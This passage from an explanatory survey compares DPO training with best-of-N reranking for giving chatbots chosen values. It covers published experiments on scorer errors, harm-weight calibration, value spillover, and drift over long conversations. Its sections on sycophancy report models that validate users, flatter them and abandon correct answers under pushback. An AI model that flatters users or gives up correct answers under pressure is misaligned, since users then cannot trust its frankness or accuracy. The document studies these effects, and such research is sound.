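Few published experiments run DPO and reranking from the same starting model. For a fair test, both methods should also learn from the same judgements, and the reranker's own scorer should not judge the results. Computing per message is hard to equalise, because best-of-N generates N replies where a DPO model generates one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark paper for reward models, describes best-of-N as inference-time scaling rather than a baseline for training methods, because the weights of the model writing the replies don't change. It notes that comparisons with trained models are still valid in some contexts.

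The experiments below, including the one published in 2026, used models released in 2024 or earlier. Their scores are out of date, but the reasons one method beat the other may still apply to newer models.

### Best-of-128 in the original DPO paper

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant. Each dialogue ends with two replies, one marked as preferred. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B to imitate the preferred replies and used the result as the reference model for both methods. For DPO, they trained this model further on the pairs. For best-of-128, they left it unchanged, sampled 128 replies to each prompt, and kept the one scored highest by a reward model learned from the same preferences. GPT-4 then compared each method's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset.

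With each method at its best sampling temperature, DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better while generating only one reply per message. Reranking's gains had levelled off by 128 draws, but that doesn't necessarily mean the scorer was bad. Even a perfect scorer would have had little left to gain in win rate, because going from 64 to 128 draws moves the winner's average rank only from about the 98th percentile of the reference model's replies to the 99th. On summaries of Reddit posts, with the larger GPT-J model, DPO's highest win rate was also higher than best-of-N's.

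The size of DPO's lead is uncertain because it was measured using GPT-4's choices. Rafailov and colleagues compared those choices with people's on summaries by DPO and by PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4's choices matched people's 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). But GPT-4's choices also depended on the prompt. DPO won 47% of the comparisons when the researchers asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Among human judges, DPO won 58%. The human study didn't include best-of-N, so a small lead over best-of-128 could have come from the wording of GPT-4's prompt.

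### Tulu 3 with 1,024 draws

Faria and Smith used three models released by the Tulu 3 developers: the 8-billion-parameter model before DPO, the same model after DPO, and a reward model trained on the same preference data. They drew 1,024 replies to each question and measured accuracy on five benchmarks, four of which have definite answers. The fifth, IFEval, checks whether a reply follows detailed instructions.

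The paper's own method, QAlign, approaches the tilted distribution by repeatedly rewriting replies. DPO trains the model towards the same distribution, so comparing the two methods shows how sampling differs from training as a way to reach it.

QAlign produces many replies and then chooses one. For questions with definite answers, it uses a majority vote, returning the most common answer. For IFEval, it picks the reply that shares the most words with the others. Faria and Smith applied the same procedure to ordinary replies from the models before and after DPO. They also tried weighted voting, in which each reply's vote counts in proportion to exp(score/β).

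| Model and selection method | MATH500 (harder maths) | GSM8K (school maths) | TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO, best-of-1,024 | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Before DPO, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Before DPO, weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
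| Before DPO, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| After DPO, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

The DPO model with majority voting is 12.1 points ahead of best-of-N, but most of that gap comes from the voting. Majority voting without DPO training beats best-of-N by 8.8 points, and adding DPO training raises the lead by another 3.3. Faria and Smith's table doesn't include the accuracy of a single DPO reply, which is what a developer would normally send, so it can't show whether DPO beats reranking in ordinary use.

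Best-of-N improved on the unaided model. Faria and Smith report that QAlign's average is 57% higher than a single reply's, which implies that a single reply averages about 43%. Best-of-1,024 raised that average by about 11 points, while a vote that ignored the scorer raised it by about 20.

On harder mathematics, weighted voting reached 53.0% and best-of-N 31.6% with the same kind of draws and the same scorer. Weighted voting also beat plain voting, so the scores were informative. Best-of-N did worse because it relies on the single highest score, which a wrong answer can receive through one large scoring error. On IFEval, weighting the replies by score lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 49.5%, so the scores there were misleading more generally.

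QAlign's lead over DPO with voting is also narrower than the averages suggest. The DPO model did slightly better on three of the five benchmarks. Most of QAlign's advantage comes from TruthfulQA, and without it QAlign averages 70.9% and the DPO model 70.7%. Such similar scores are close to what the theory predicts for two methods with the same target, although the scorer and the DPO model may not have learned identical preferences from the data.

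Voting is a poor substitute for a scorer when the aim is to change how a chatbot behaves. In the caring example, 60% of the reference model's replies tell the user what to do, so a majority vote over 1,024 replies would choose one of these almost every time. Voting over the tilted distribution at β = 1 would usually choose hedging, the most common kind of reply there. It would choose a reply that helps the user decide only with a stronger tilt, such as β = 0.5. The high scores for voting therefore apply to tasks where the reference model's most common answer is usually right, which isn't true of conduct the developer is trying to introduce.

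### Literary translation with 60 draws

A translation test gave mixed results. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO and best-of-60 as baselines for their own planning method. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to translate paragraphs of Chinese literature into English, Russian and German.

To create the preference data, Llama, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o each translated 2,000 paragraphs per language. The translation that scored best on MetricX, an automatic metric, became the chosen reply, and the worst became the rejected one. These pairs trained both the DPO model and the reranker's scorer, which ordered 88.5% of validation pairs correctly. A different metric, based on COMET, scored the final translations. A second measure was the share of sentences in the source or translation with no counterpart in the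 other, usually because the model had omitted or added something.

Each cell gives the quality score, followed by the share of unmatched sentences:

| Method | English | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 84.4 (10.5%) | 86.3 (4.2%) | 89.0 (4.4%) |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 (3.6%) | 84.9 (3.9%) | 82.7 (10.8%) |
| DPO | 90.2 (1.3%) | 82.2 (6.6%) | 93.5 (0.0%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.5 (0.3%) | 89.1 (1.9%) | 93.5 (0.2%) |

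Reranking scored slightly higher than DPO in English, though with more unmatched sentences. It was also ahead in Russian, where both methods did worse than the original model. In German, DPO led by almost 11 points and reranking made the translations worse.

The German result may be due to the preference data, in which GPT-4o wrote the best translation in 91% of the German and Russian comparisons but only 63% of the English ones. A scorer can do well on such pairs by learning to recognise GPT-4o's translations, which doesn't help it choose among 60 translations by Llama. Reranking helped only in English, where the winners were more varied. Three languages are too few to confirm this explanation, and Llama's ability also differs between them. Still, the possibility is a good reason for developers to test a scorer on replies from the chatbot it will be used with, rather than on pairs from several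 models.

Training could use GPT-4o's better translations, whereas reranking could only select from Llama's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset equalled or beat DPO in all three languages. When a developer has good examples of the desired replies, DPO may offer little beyond supervised fine-tuning on them.

Wang and colleagues also tested DPO and best-of-20 on prompts from Anthropic's dataset that call for long replies. They report that DPO was the strongest of the trained baselines and best-of-20 the strongest of the methods that leave the weights unchanged. They used GPT-4 to compare each with the planning method, but not to compare the two with each other. They plot the average score their reward model gave each method, which puts the two on one scale, but this measure favours methods that select replies with the same reward model.

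### Helpfulness and harm with 20 draws

The experiment that comes closest to giving a chatbot chosen values is in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026). They wanted replies that were as helpful as possible without exceeding a limit on average harm. Their reference models were Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, each fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers.

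They trained two scorers on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preference labels for helpfulness and harm. If r is a reply's helpfulness score and c its harm score, the reranker draws 20 replies and sends the one with the highest value of

$$r-w\,c$$

where w is the weight on harm. Suppose one reply scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and another scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. With w = 0 the reranker sends the first, and with any w above 0.5 it sends the second.

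Developers often set such weights by hand. Here the developer instead chooses τ, the highest acceptable average harm, and a calibration procedure finds w. The software draws 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts and scores them all. For a trial value of w, it estimates the average harm of the tilted distribution for one prompt as

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{20} c_k\,e^{(r_k-w c_k)/\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{20} e^{(r_k-w c_k)/\beta}}$$

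and averages this over the prompts. A larger w never increases the result, so the software can home in on the w that gives exactly τ by repeatedly halving the range. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the calibration on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took a value near the top of the resulting range, in case real prompts differed from the calibration prompts. This took about two minutes. The chosen weights were 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen.

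The next table shows how the Llama reranker performed under different limits. Lower harm scores are better, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

| Limit on average harm (τ) | Weight on harm (w) | Average harm with best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No weight is enough | n/a |

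The reranker met every achievable limit. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raised the weight about tenfold, so that helpfulness hardly affected the choice. No weight could reach −5.00, because the reference model doesn't write enough replies with such low harm scores. Because the procedure limits only average harm, it can miss rare but severe failures, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge.

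One experiment compared the reranker with two fine-tuned models. SafeDPO alters the preference pairs to take account of the harm labels, then applies DPO to them. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning with separate helpfulness and harm scores. The experiment didn't include ordinary DPO, so SafeDPO is the nearest comparison.

A pair of 7-billion-parameter reward models from the Beaver family and GPT-4o-mini scored the Llama replies to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. According to the reward models' scores, reranking with the calibrated weight was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were roughly level for the two methods. Safe-RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on both sets of scores. Reranking was the best of the methods that left the model's weights unchanged, but the others were forms of token-by-token guidance.

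Whether calibration appeared to matter depended on the judge. The Beaver models rated the replies as highly harmful at w = 0 and much safer at w = 0.6, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed between w = 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating overall quality, because its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. This is plausible, but it leaves the Beaver models' ratings as the only evidence that the weight made replies safer. The Beaver models come from the same research group as the BeaverTails data, so they may share some of the scorers' errors. Human ratings would be a better test.

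### Why reranking did badly on Tulu 3 and well on safety

Best-of-N did much worse than the DPO model in the Tulu 3 experiment, but matched or slightly beat SafeDPO in the safety experiment. The experiments differ in the number of draws, the scorer and the task. The second-to-last column of this table gives the upper limit on the reranker's KL divergence, calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Experiment | N | Judge | Most divergence (nats) | Reranking compared with DPO |
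|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | 20 | Beaver models, GPT-4o-mini | 2.05 | Level with SafeDPO or slightly ahead |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Translation metric | 3.11 | Ahead in Russian, mixed in English, far behind in German |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 128 | GPT-4 | 3.86 | Level or behind |
| Faria and Smith | 1,024 | Mostly correct answers | 5.93 | Far behind DPO with voting |

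In a separate experiment, Faria and Smith trained a scorer for school mathematics, using pairs of right and wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As N, the number of draws, rose towards 4,096, the accuracy of best-of-N on GSM8K improved, overtaking QAlign for a time, and then fell. The chatbot, scorer and questions stayed the same throughout, so the extra draws must have caused the fall.

With the general Tulu 3 scorer, the decline began at a smaller N, so the 53.5% average at 1,024 draws understates what reranking could have achieved with a better N. Faria and Smith's results support the conclusion that best-of-N is ineffective with this scorer and a very large N, which is narrower than their own conclusion that it is not an effective method for real-world alignment problems. The guarantee that Sriraman and Block proved for best-of-N applies only when the developer has tuned N.

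Faria and Smith also derive a rough conversion from N to the β of the tilted distribution. If a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, it is

$$\beta\approx s\left(\sqrt{2\log N}-\frac{\log\log N+\log 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\log N}}\right)^{-1}$$

This gives about 0.59s for 20 draws and 0.32s for 1,024, so drawing 51 times as many replies makes the tilt nearly twice as strong. QAlign uses more computation to bring the replies closer to a fixed target instead of strengthening the tilt, and its accuracy kept improving.

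Best-of-60 made German translations worse, while best-of-128 in the 2023 dialogues levelled off without a reported decline, so the number of draws can't be the whole explanation. Whether a given N is too large depends on the scorer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every reply correctly is optimal for best-of-N whatever N is. (In reinforcement learning, such a scorer can do worse than a less accurate one.) Falling accuracy at large N is therefore evidence that the scorer is misranking replies near the top.

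Two further results suggest that how well reranking works depends on the scorer. Faria and Smith applied their school-mathematics scorer to GSM-Symbolic, a set of similar problems with changed numbers and irrelevant extra clauses. Best-of-N lost more accuracy than majority voting, which doesn't use the scorer. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that reranking worked better with scorers whose rankings were closer to those of the reward model acting as judge.

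Scoring was easier in the safety experiment. Chittepu and colleagues trained the scorers on the two qualities they wanted to measure, and took the training and test prompts from the same dataset. The Tulu 3 scorer was trained on general chat preferences and used a single number to rate answers on mathematics, knowledge and formatting.

The effect of the task is harder to separate from the effect of the scorer. A mathematical solution can look convincing but be wrong because of one step, whereas a harmful reply is often recognisable from its general content. The measures also differ, since an exact answer is either right or wrong, while the Beaver judges give partial credit for a slightly more helpful reply. An experiment to isolate the effect of the task would need equally accurate scorers for both tasks and the same range of N. Until someone runs it, the number of draws and the quality of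 the scorer are better-supported explanations.

### Reranking the replies of a DPO model

A developer can combine the two methods by having the reranker draw its candidates from a DPO model. In the caring example, the ideal DPO model at β = 1 helps the user decide 34% of the time. Best-of-4 reranking of that model's replies raises this to 81%, whereas reranking the reference model's replies takes 16 draws to reach the same rate. If training has already made the desired reply nearly certain, as it would at β = 0.1, reranking adds almost nothing.

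There is little good experimental evidence on combining DPO with reranking. Faria and Smith had both a DPO model and a scorer trained on the same data, but they combined the DPO model only with voting. With voting, the DPO model started with fewer errors than the model before DPO and stopped improving sooner as the number of draws grew. Reranking might show the same pattern, with a small number of draws providing most of the benefit.

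The combination can also double the effect of a mistake. Suppose again that 1% of the reference model's replies flatter the user into quitting, and that the reranker's scorer wrongly gives them the highest score. If the DPO labels contain the same error, training makes flattery more common before the reranker selects for it again:

| System (all with the flawed scorer) | Helps | Flatters |
|---|---|---|
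| Best-of-16 on the reference model | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Best-of-4 on a DPO model trained on labels with the same flaw | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-4 on a DPO model trained on correct labels | 0.80 | 0.02 |

These figures assume ideal DPO solutions at β = 1. When the DPO labels share the scorer's error, the combined system produces flattering answers twice as often as best-of-16 alone. When the labels are correct, flattery nearly disappears even though the reranker still uses the flawed scorer, because training has made flattering candidates rarer. A developer who combines the methods should therefore get the training labels and the reranker's scores from different sources where possible.

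The final evaluation needs a third source of judgement, because the scorer used for best-of-4 will rank the reply it selects above a single reply from the same model 80% of the time, whether or not its scores are accurate.

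## How far the chosen values carry to other behaviour and longer conversations

DPO changes the weights that produce every reply, so training on preference pairs about family dilemmas can also change replies about tax forms. A reranker's effect on a tax question depends on how its scorer rates the candidate replies. Several teams have recently measured how far DPO's effects spread, but their experiments did not include a reranker, so the conclusions about reranking below are inferred from how reranking works.

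### Side effects on one message and on others

Leaving the weights alone doesn't prevent off-target shifts. Suppose that warmer replies to a message tend to get higher scores, with a correlation of ρ among the reference model's replies. If average warmth rises in a straight line with the score, any method that favours replies purely by score changes the two averages in proportion:

$$\Delta_{\text{warmth}}=\rho\;\Delta_{\text{score}}$$

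with both measured in standard deviations. Best-of-16 raises a normally distributed score by 1.77 standard deviations, so at ρ = 0.2 it raises warmth by 0.35. If β is set so that DPO's ideal solution raises the score by the same amount, warmth rises by the same 0.35. On a message like those in the training data, then, neither method has an advantage in principle.

The two methods differ on messages the developer didn't have in mind. A reranker scores the candidates for each new message separately. If the scorer gives every candidate reply to a tax question the same rating because respect for the user's decisions has no bearing on it, the software picks one at random and the user gets an ordinary reply. The developer can also switch the reranker off for tax questions.

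But a scorer can score an unfamiliar case wrongly. Suppose 20% of the reference model's replies to "Which box does my pension go in?" avoid a direct answer, and the scorer wrongly counts this as respect for the user's decisions. Best-of-16 then sends an evasive reply 97% of the time. The damage is limited because best-of-16 can't make any kind of reply more than 16 times as common. A kind of reply that appears one time in a thousand can reach at most 1.6%.

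DPO has neither the separate check nor the limit. Its effect on the reply to the pension question depends on how the network's weights connect that question with the family dilemmas in the preference pairs. The developer doesn't choose those connections and can only discover their effect by testing.

### Spillover between values

Liu and colleagues, who drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, ran a large test of this kind on four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A base model can continue a text but hasn't learned to chat, so they first taught each one to follow instructions, using about 20,000 examples that involved none of the 66 values. They then made 49 copies of each model and trained each copy on a single value, using DPO with 4,000 preference pairs and β = 0.1.

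They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. In one, a gardener demands a single yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, although the answer depends on local conditions. A language model judged how well each reply followed each of the two values, and the average over scenarios gave every value a score between 0 and 1. If training on one value moved another value's score from a to a′, the spillover is

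$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[8pt] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

A spillover of 0.3 means that training closed 30% of the gap to a perfect score, while a spillover of −0.3 means that the score fell by 30% of its starting value.

When a copy of Qwen3 8B was trained on one value, that value rose by an average of 17 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The other 65 values moved up or down by an average of 10 points each, so together they made up most of the total change. In the worst case, an untrained value fell by 70 points. Each value appeared in about 340 scenarios, so chance alone would produce apparent shifts of only about 3 points.

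An average that ignores the sign of each change can't show whether other values usually rise or fall. Some falls are almost unavoidable in this test, because a reply can take only one of the two actions and a gain for one value is usually a loss for its rival. The scores measure which value takes priority when two conflict, so a chatbot that now gives the gardener a plain yes may still express uncertainty when nobody is pressing for a quick answer.

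Comparing the written descriptions of two values hardly helped to predict the spillover before training. The similarity of the descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured spillovers, over both DPO and imitation training. Liu and colleagues got much better predictions from activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text. For each value, they had the base model write replies that followed the value and replies that opposed it, and subtracted the average activations for the second set from those for the first. They tried several activation-based measures, including the similarity between two values' differences, and the best had a correlation of 0.45 with the spillovers.

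A correlation of 0.45 can help a developer decide which values to test first, but it is too weak to replace testing. No symmetric measure could have scored above about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, and training on honesty, for example, may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

Trying the pairs on a small model first looks more useful. The pattern of spillovers from DPO was very similar in all four models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between any two models. This is partly because all the runs used the same pairs, scenarios and judge, but a developer who plans to train a 32-billion-parameter model could still train a 7-billion-parameter one on the same pairs first to see which values move. The training method made more difference than the model did. Within one model, the spillovers from DPO and from imitating synthetic examples correlated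 at only 0.60 to 0.69.

### Why standard preference data barely move values

DPO doesn't always change a chatbot's values this much. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At regular intervals, they gave the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

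Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the change in the values the models expressed. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older OpenAI models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of staying neutral on immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the run. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of expressing support rose by 15 points. Neither dataset is meant to teach opinions about immigration, so the reference model for DPO may already have values that nobody selected.

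DPO on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, then changed the model's stances much less. On abortion, immigration and climate change, none of the three stances moved by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference pairs were the reason, since the chosen and rejected replies often took the same position and differed only in style or tone. To check this, they had a larger model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. DPO on these pairs raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive reply was the chosen one. When they reversed the labels, opposition increased but didn't become the most common stance. Opposition had been rare before DPO, and DPO's gains are relative to the reference model.

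Liu and colleagues took many of their pairs from the same public datasets, including UltraFeedback, but kept only those with a clear contrast on the value, and their training did shift the values it targeted. The two teams measured values differently, so their figures aren't comparable, but the results suggest that the selection of pairs matters more than the choice of dataset. A developer who trains a chatbot on a general preference dataset to make it more honest may change little except its style.

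A reranker needs a similar contrast among the candidates for each message, or its scorer can choose only between styles.

### Side effects of training in a single value

Training a chatbot to express one value can change others that a developer wouldn't think to check. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models to express one of 15 traits, from empathy and honesty to deception, which they included to study safety. They used eight models from 2024, some base models and the rest already trained to follow instructions. For each trait, they picked pairs of replies from existing datasets in which exactly one reply expressed it, and made that reply the chosen one. They also tried putting an instruction to express the trait before the conversation.

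The table shows how often the trait appeared in replies to 6,360 prompts about political issues, averaged over the traits and models:

| Models | Unchanged | Instruction only | DPO only | Instruction and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five models that already followed instructions | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

At β = 0.1, DPO alone made little difference to the models that already followed instructions, which are the closest to what a developer would start from when building a chatbot. Most of the combined effect of DPO and the instruction came from the instruction. With the instruction in place, lowering β to 0.01 raised the share of replies that expressed fairness from 47% to 82%, and the share that expressed privacy from 15% to 50%.

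When Arora and colleagues combined the two, related traits appeared as well. Training for creativity also brought out innovation, and training for justice brought out fairness. In simulated conversations, all 15 versions expressed more empathy and validated the user's feelings more than the unchanged models did. Refusals of harmful requests became more common after training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law, and less common after training for violence or deception. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence did. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

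Only the trained model in the comparison was given an instruction, so the instruction, rather than the changed weights, may have caused much of the extra warmth. This matters for the comparison with reranking because an instruction, like reranking, leaves the weights unchanged. The training pairs were also imprecise. Human annotators confirmed the intended trait in 77% of the chosen replies overall, but in only 38% of those meant to show empathy.

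### Sycophancy after training on a group's opinions

The extra validation that Arora and colleagues found is one aspect of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or frankness. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, examined whether training a chatbot to share a group's opinions also makes it more sycophantic. They turned 1,330 questions from Pew surveys into chat messages and chose 13 groups of Americans, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for another. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them from 2024, by DPO and also by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone.

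On survey questions that weren't in the training data, the unchanged models favoured the group's most common answer 40% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 45% and DPO to 47%. DPO gained more in 83% of the 52 matched comparisons between the two methods. Under DPO, the rate rose from 40% to 53% for Democrats but from 35% to 42% for Republicans, although both groups had the same number of pairs.

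Zhao and colleagues then measured sycophancy in seven ways, using messages that didn't name any group. Some were Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Others were factual questions, followed by an automated "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Supervised fine-tuning made all 52 models blunter in their replies to the Reddit posts, by more than a point on a five-point scale. DPO changed little about how blunt the models were, how much they validated the poster or how far they accepted the poster's version of events.

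Small average changes under DPO hid differences between groups. Models trained on Republican answers validated the Reddit authors less in all four cases, and models trained on Democratic answers validated them more in three of the four. After the pushback, models trained on Democratic answers abandoned a correct answer on about 10% of the questions, and those trained on Republican answers did so on 13%. A single sycophancy score would have hidden many of these changes. Nine of the 52 DPO models hardly changed on the average of the seven measures, but each of the nine changed by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

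The changes in validation may not be changes in sycophancy. In one example, the writer had left work for hours to see a grandmother in hospital and then clashed with a supervisor over a lunch break. A model trained on Democratic answers took the writer's side, while one trained on Republican answers defended workplace rules. For both models, the most similar training example was about reducing working hours for the family, with opposite answers marked as chosen. Zhao and colleagues accept that the models may have carried over an opinion about work and family instead of becoming more or less sycophantic. They also trained each model only once, so some differences between groups may be due to chance.

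The source of the labels can therefore affect behaviour that the labels don't cover. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, likewise found that models trained with DPO on ratings from different social groups behaved differently. A reranker whose scorer was trained on one group's labels could have the same bias.

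### Standing firm and accepting evidence

A developer might respond to sycophancy by training the chatbot to stand by its answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested what else this changes. The model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and adds "Are you sure?" If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note with evidence for the right one. The researchers count how often the model gives way in the first case and how often it corrects itself in the second. A good chatbot would rarely give way and would usually correct itself.

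Before any training, the four models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, gave way to unsupported pressure 17% to 74% of the time. They corrected themselves 54% to 64% of the time. Ma and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs that rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, and separately on a mixture that also rewarded accepting evidence. The table gives the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

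| Benchmark | Gives way (pressure pairs only) | Corrects itself (pressure pairs only) | Gives way (both kinds) | Corrects itself (both kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (numerical reasoning) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

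On fact-checking, the model trained only on pressure pairs became much firmer but largely stopped accepting evidence. This may be because the chosen reply in every pair keeps the original answer, so a model can satisfy the pairs by never changing its answer. On PopQA, however, the same kind of training improved both behaviours, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Across four models and four benchmarks, training on pressure pairs reduced unsupported yielding in 12 of the 16 cases. In nine of those 12, the model became worse at accepting evidence from a reference note or the user's own words, though some of the declines were small. The four failures were all with Qwen3 8B, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more often afterwards. Training on both kinds of pair helped, but in seven of the 16 cases the two behaviours still didn't both improve.

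Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same components inside the models were involved in giving way and in accepting evidence. They saw a similar trade-off when they adjusted the activations during generation instead of changing the weights. Reranking doesn't alter activations, so it wouldn't have this problem. But a scorer with the rubric "stands by its answer" would still score candidates that ignore good evidence higher. A better rubric would reward standing firm against bare insistence and changing the answer when the user supplies a reason. The scorer would then have to tell insistence from reasons, and a language model used as the scorer might have the same weakness as the chatbot. All four chatbots were less likely to accept the same evidence when the user presented it as a personal belief. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 61% to 54%.

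### Conversations in which the user keeps pushing

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test than a single challenge. It simulated ten-turn conversations in which the user keeps pressing for one value while the developer tries to hold the chatbot to the same value or the opposite one. In one set of scenarios, the opposing values were security and self-direction, which is close to respect for the user's own decisions. In the other, they were concern for everyone's welfare and personal power. The chatbots were Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

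The four methods tested were an instruction placed before the conversation, a reminder added whenever a judge model detected that the chatbot was drifting, and two kinds of adjustment to the chatbot's activations as it wrote, one with a fixed strength and one with a variable strength. The results show what can happen to a value over a conversation, but they don't measure how well DPO or reranking would maintain one, because neither was tested.

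Liscio and colleagues tracked the values from turn to turn with a simple classifier trained to read them from the chatbot's activations. When the user and the developer pushed for opposing values, the one the chatbot had favoured without steering prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Whether the user or the developer pushed for that value mattered less.

The effect of steering often faded as the conversation continued. When the models were instructed to favour self-direction and the user pressed for security, Qwen3 14B started at 2.1 points in favour of self-direction and fell below 0.5 by the second turn. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined more slowly, from 1.1 to 0.4, and the smaller Llama model held steady. The user's pressure didn't cause all of Qwen's fall, because the model also drifted towards security when neither it nor the user was steered. The instruction would have looked successful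 in all three models if only their first replies had been tested.

The judge's reminders didn't solve the problem, and in the scenarios about self-direction and security they worked no better than a single instruction at the start. Adjusting the activations kept the chatbot to the chosen value more consistently, but in some directions it began to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Liscio and colleagues used a simulated user and did not check their classifier against human judgements, so the exact scores are less certain than the general pattern.

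In a smaller experiment that did use DPO, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then tested whether one lapse would lead to more. They inserted a reply that violated one of the values, as if the chatbot had written it, followed by the user message "Tell me more." The chatbot returned to its values more often when the six were more alike in the model's activations (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict recovery. Similar activations may therefore help a chatbot recover from a lapse, but the correlation doesn't prove that they are the cause, and the test covers only one further reply.

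### Reranking from turn to turn

A reranker applies the same scorer at the tenth turn as at the first, so its selection doesn't weaken just because the conversation is long. The candidates can still get worse, because the chatbot generates them in response to everything the user has said. If a user keeps insisting on a verdict, the candidates become more likely to contain one.

In the caring example, where 10% of the candidates help the user decide, best-of-16 sends a helpful reply 81% of the time. Suppose that after several rounds of "just tell me what to do", only 2% of the candidates help. Best-of-16 then finds a helpful one only 28% of the time, even with a perfect scorer, and getting back to 81% would take more than 80 draws. The developer could detect the change from the logged candidates and draw more when helpful ones become scarce. A DPO model that drifted in the same way would still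 generate only one reply per turn, so there would be no other candidates to choose from.

The reranker's replies also become part of the conversation. A helpful reply at the first turn may make helpful candidates more common at the second, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text so far. A lapse may have the opposite effect, like the inserted replies in the test by Liu and colleagues. Even if the turns are independent, a chatbot that helps the user decide in 81% of its replies, by either method, does so at every turn in only about one in eight ten-turn conversations.

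The scorer has to read the whole conversation to judge a late reply properly. "You should stay in your job" looks like an unwanted verdict on its own, but it may be a fair summary if the user has just worked through the options and asked for one. Single exchanges include few such cases, so a scorer or DPO model trained on them learns little about how to handle them. If the developer's rubric or preference pairs cover only opening messages, there is little reason to expect either method to produce the same behaviour at the tenth turn.

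The scenarios that Liu and colleagues used could support a direct comparison of DPO and reranking. A developer could write a rubric for each value, choose the number of candidates at which reranking raises that value as much as DPO does, and measure how much the other 65 values change. Repeating the test after several turns of pushback would show whether the candidates or the scorer's judgement deteriorates first.
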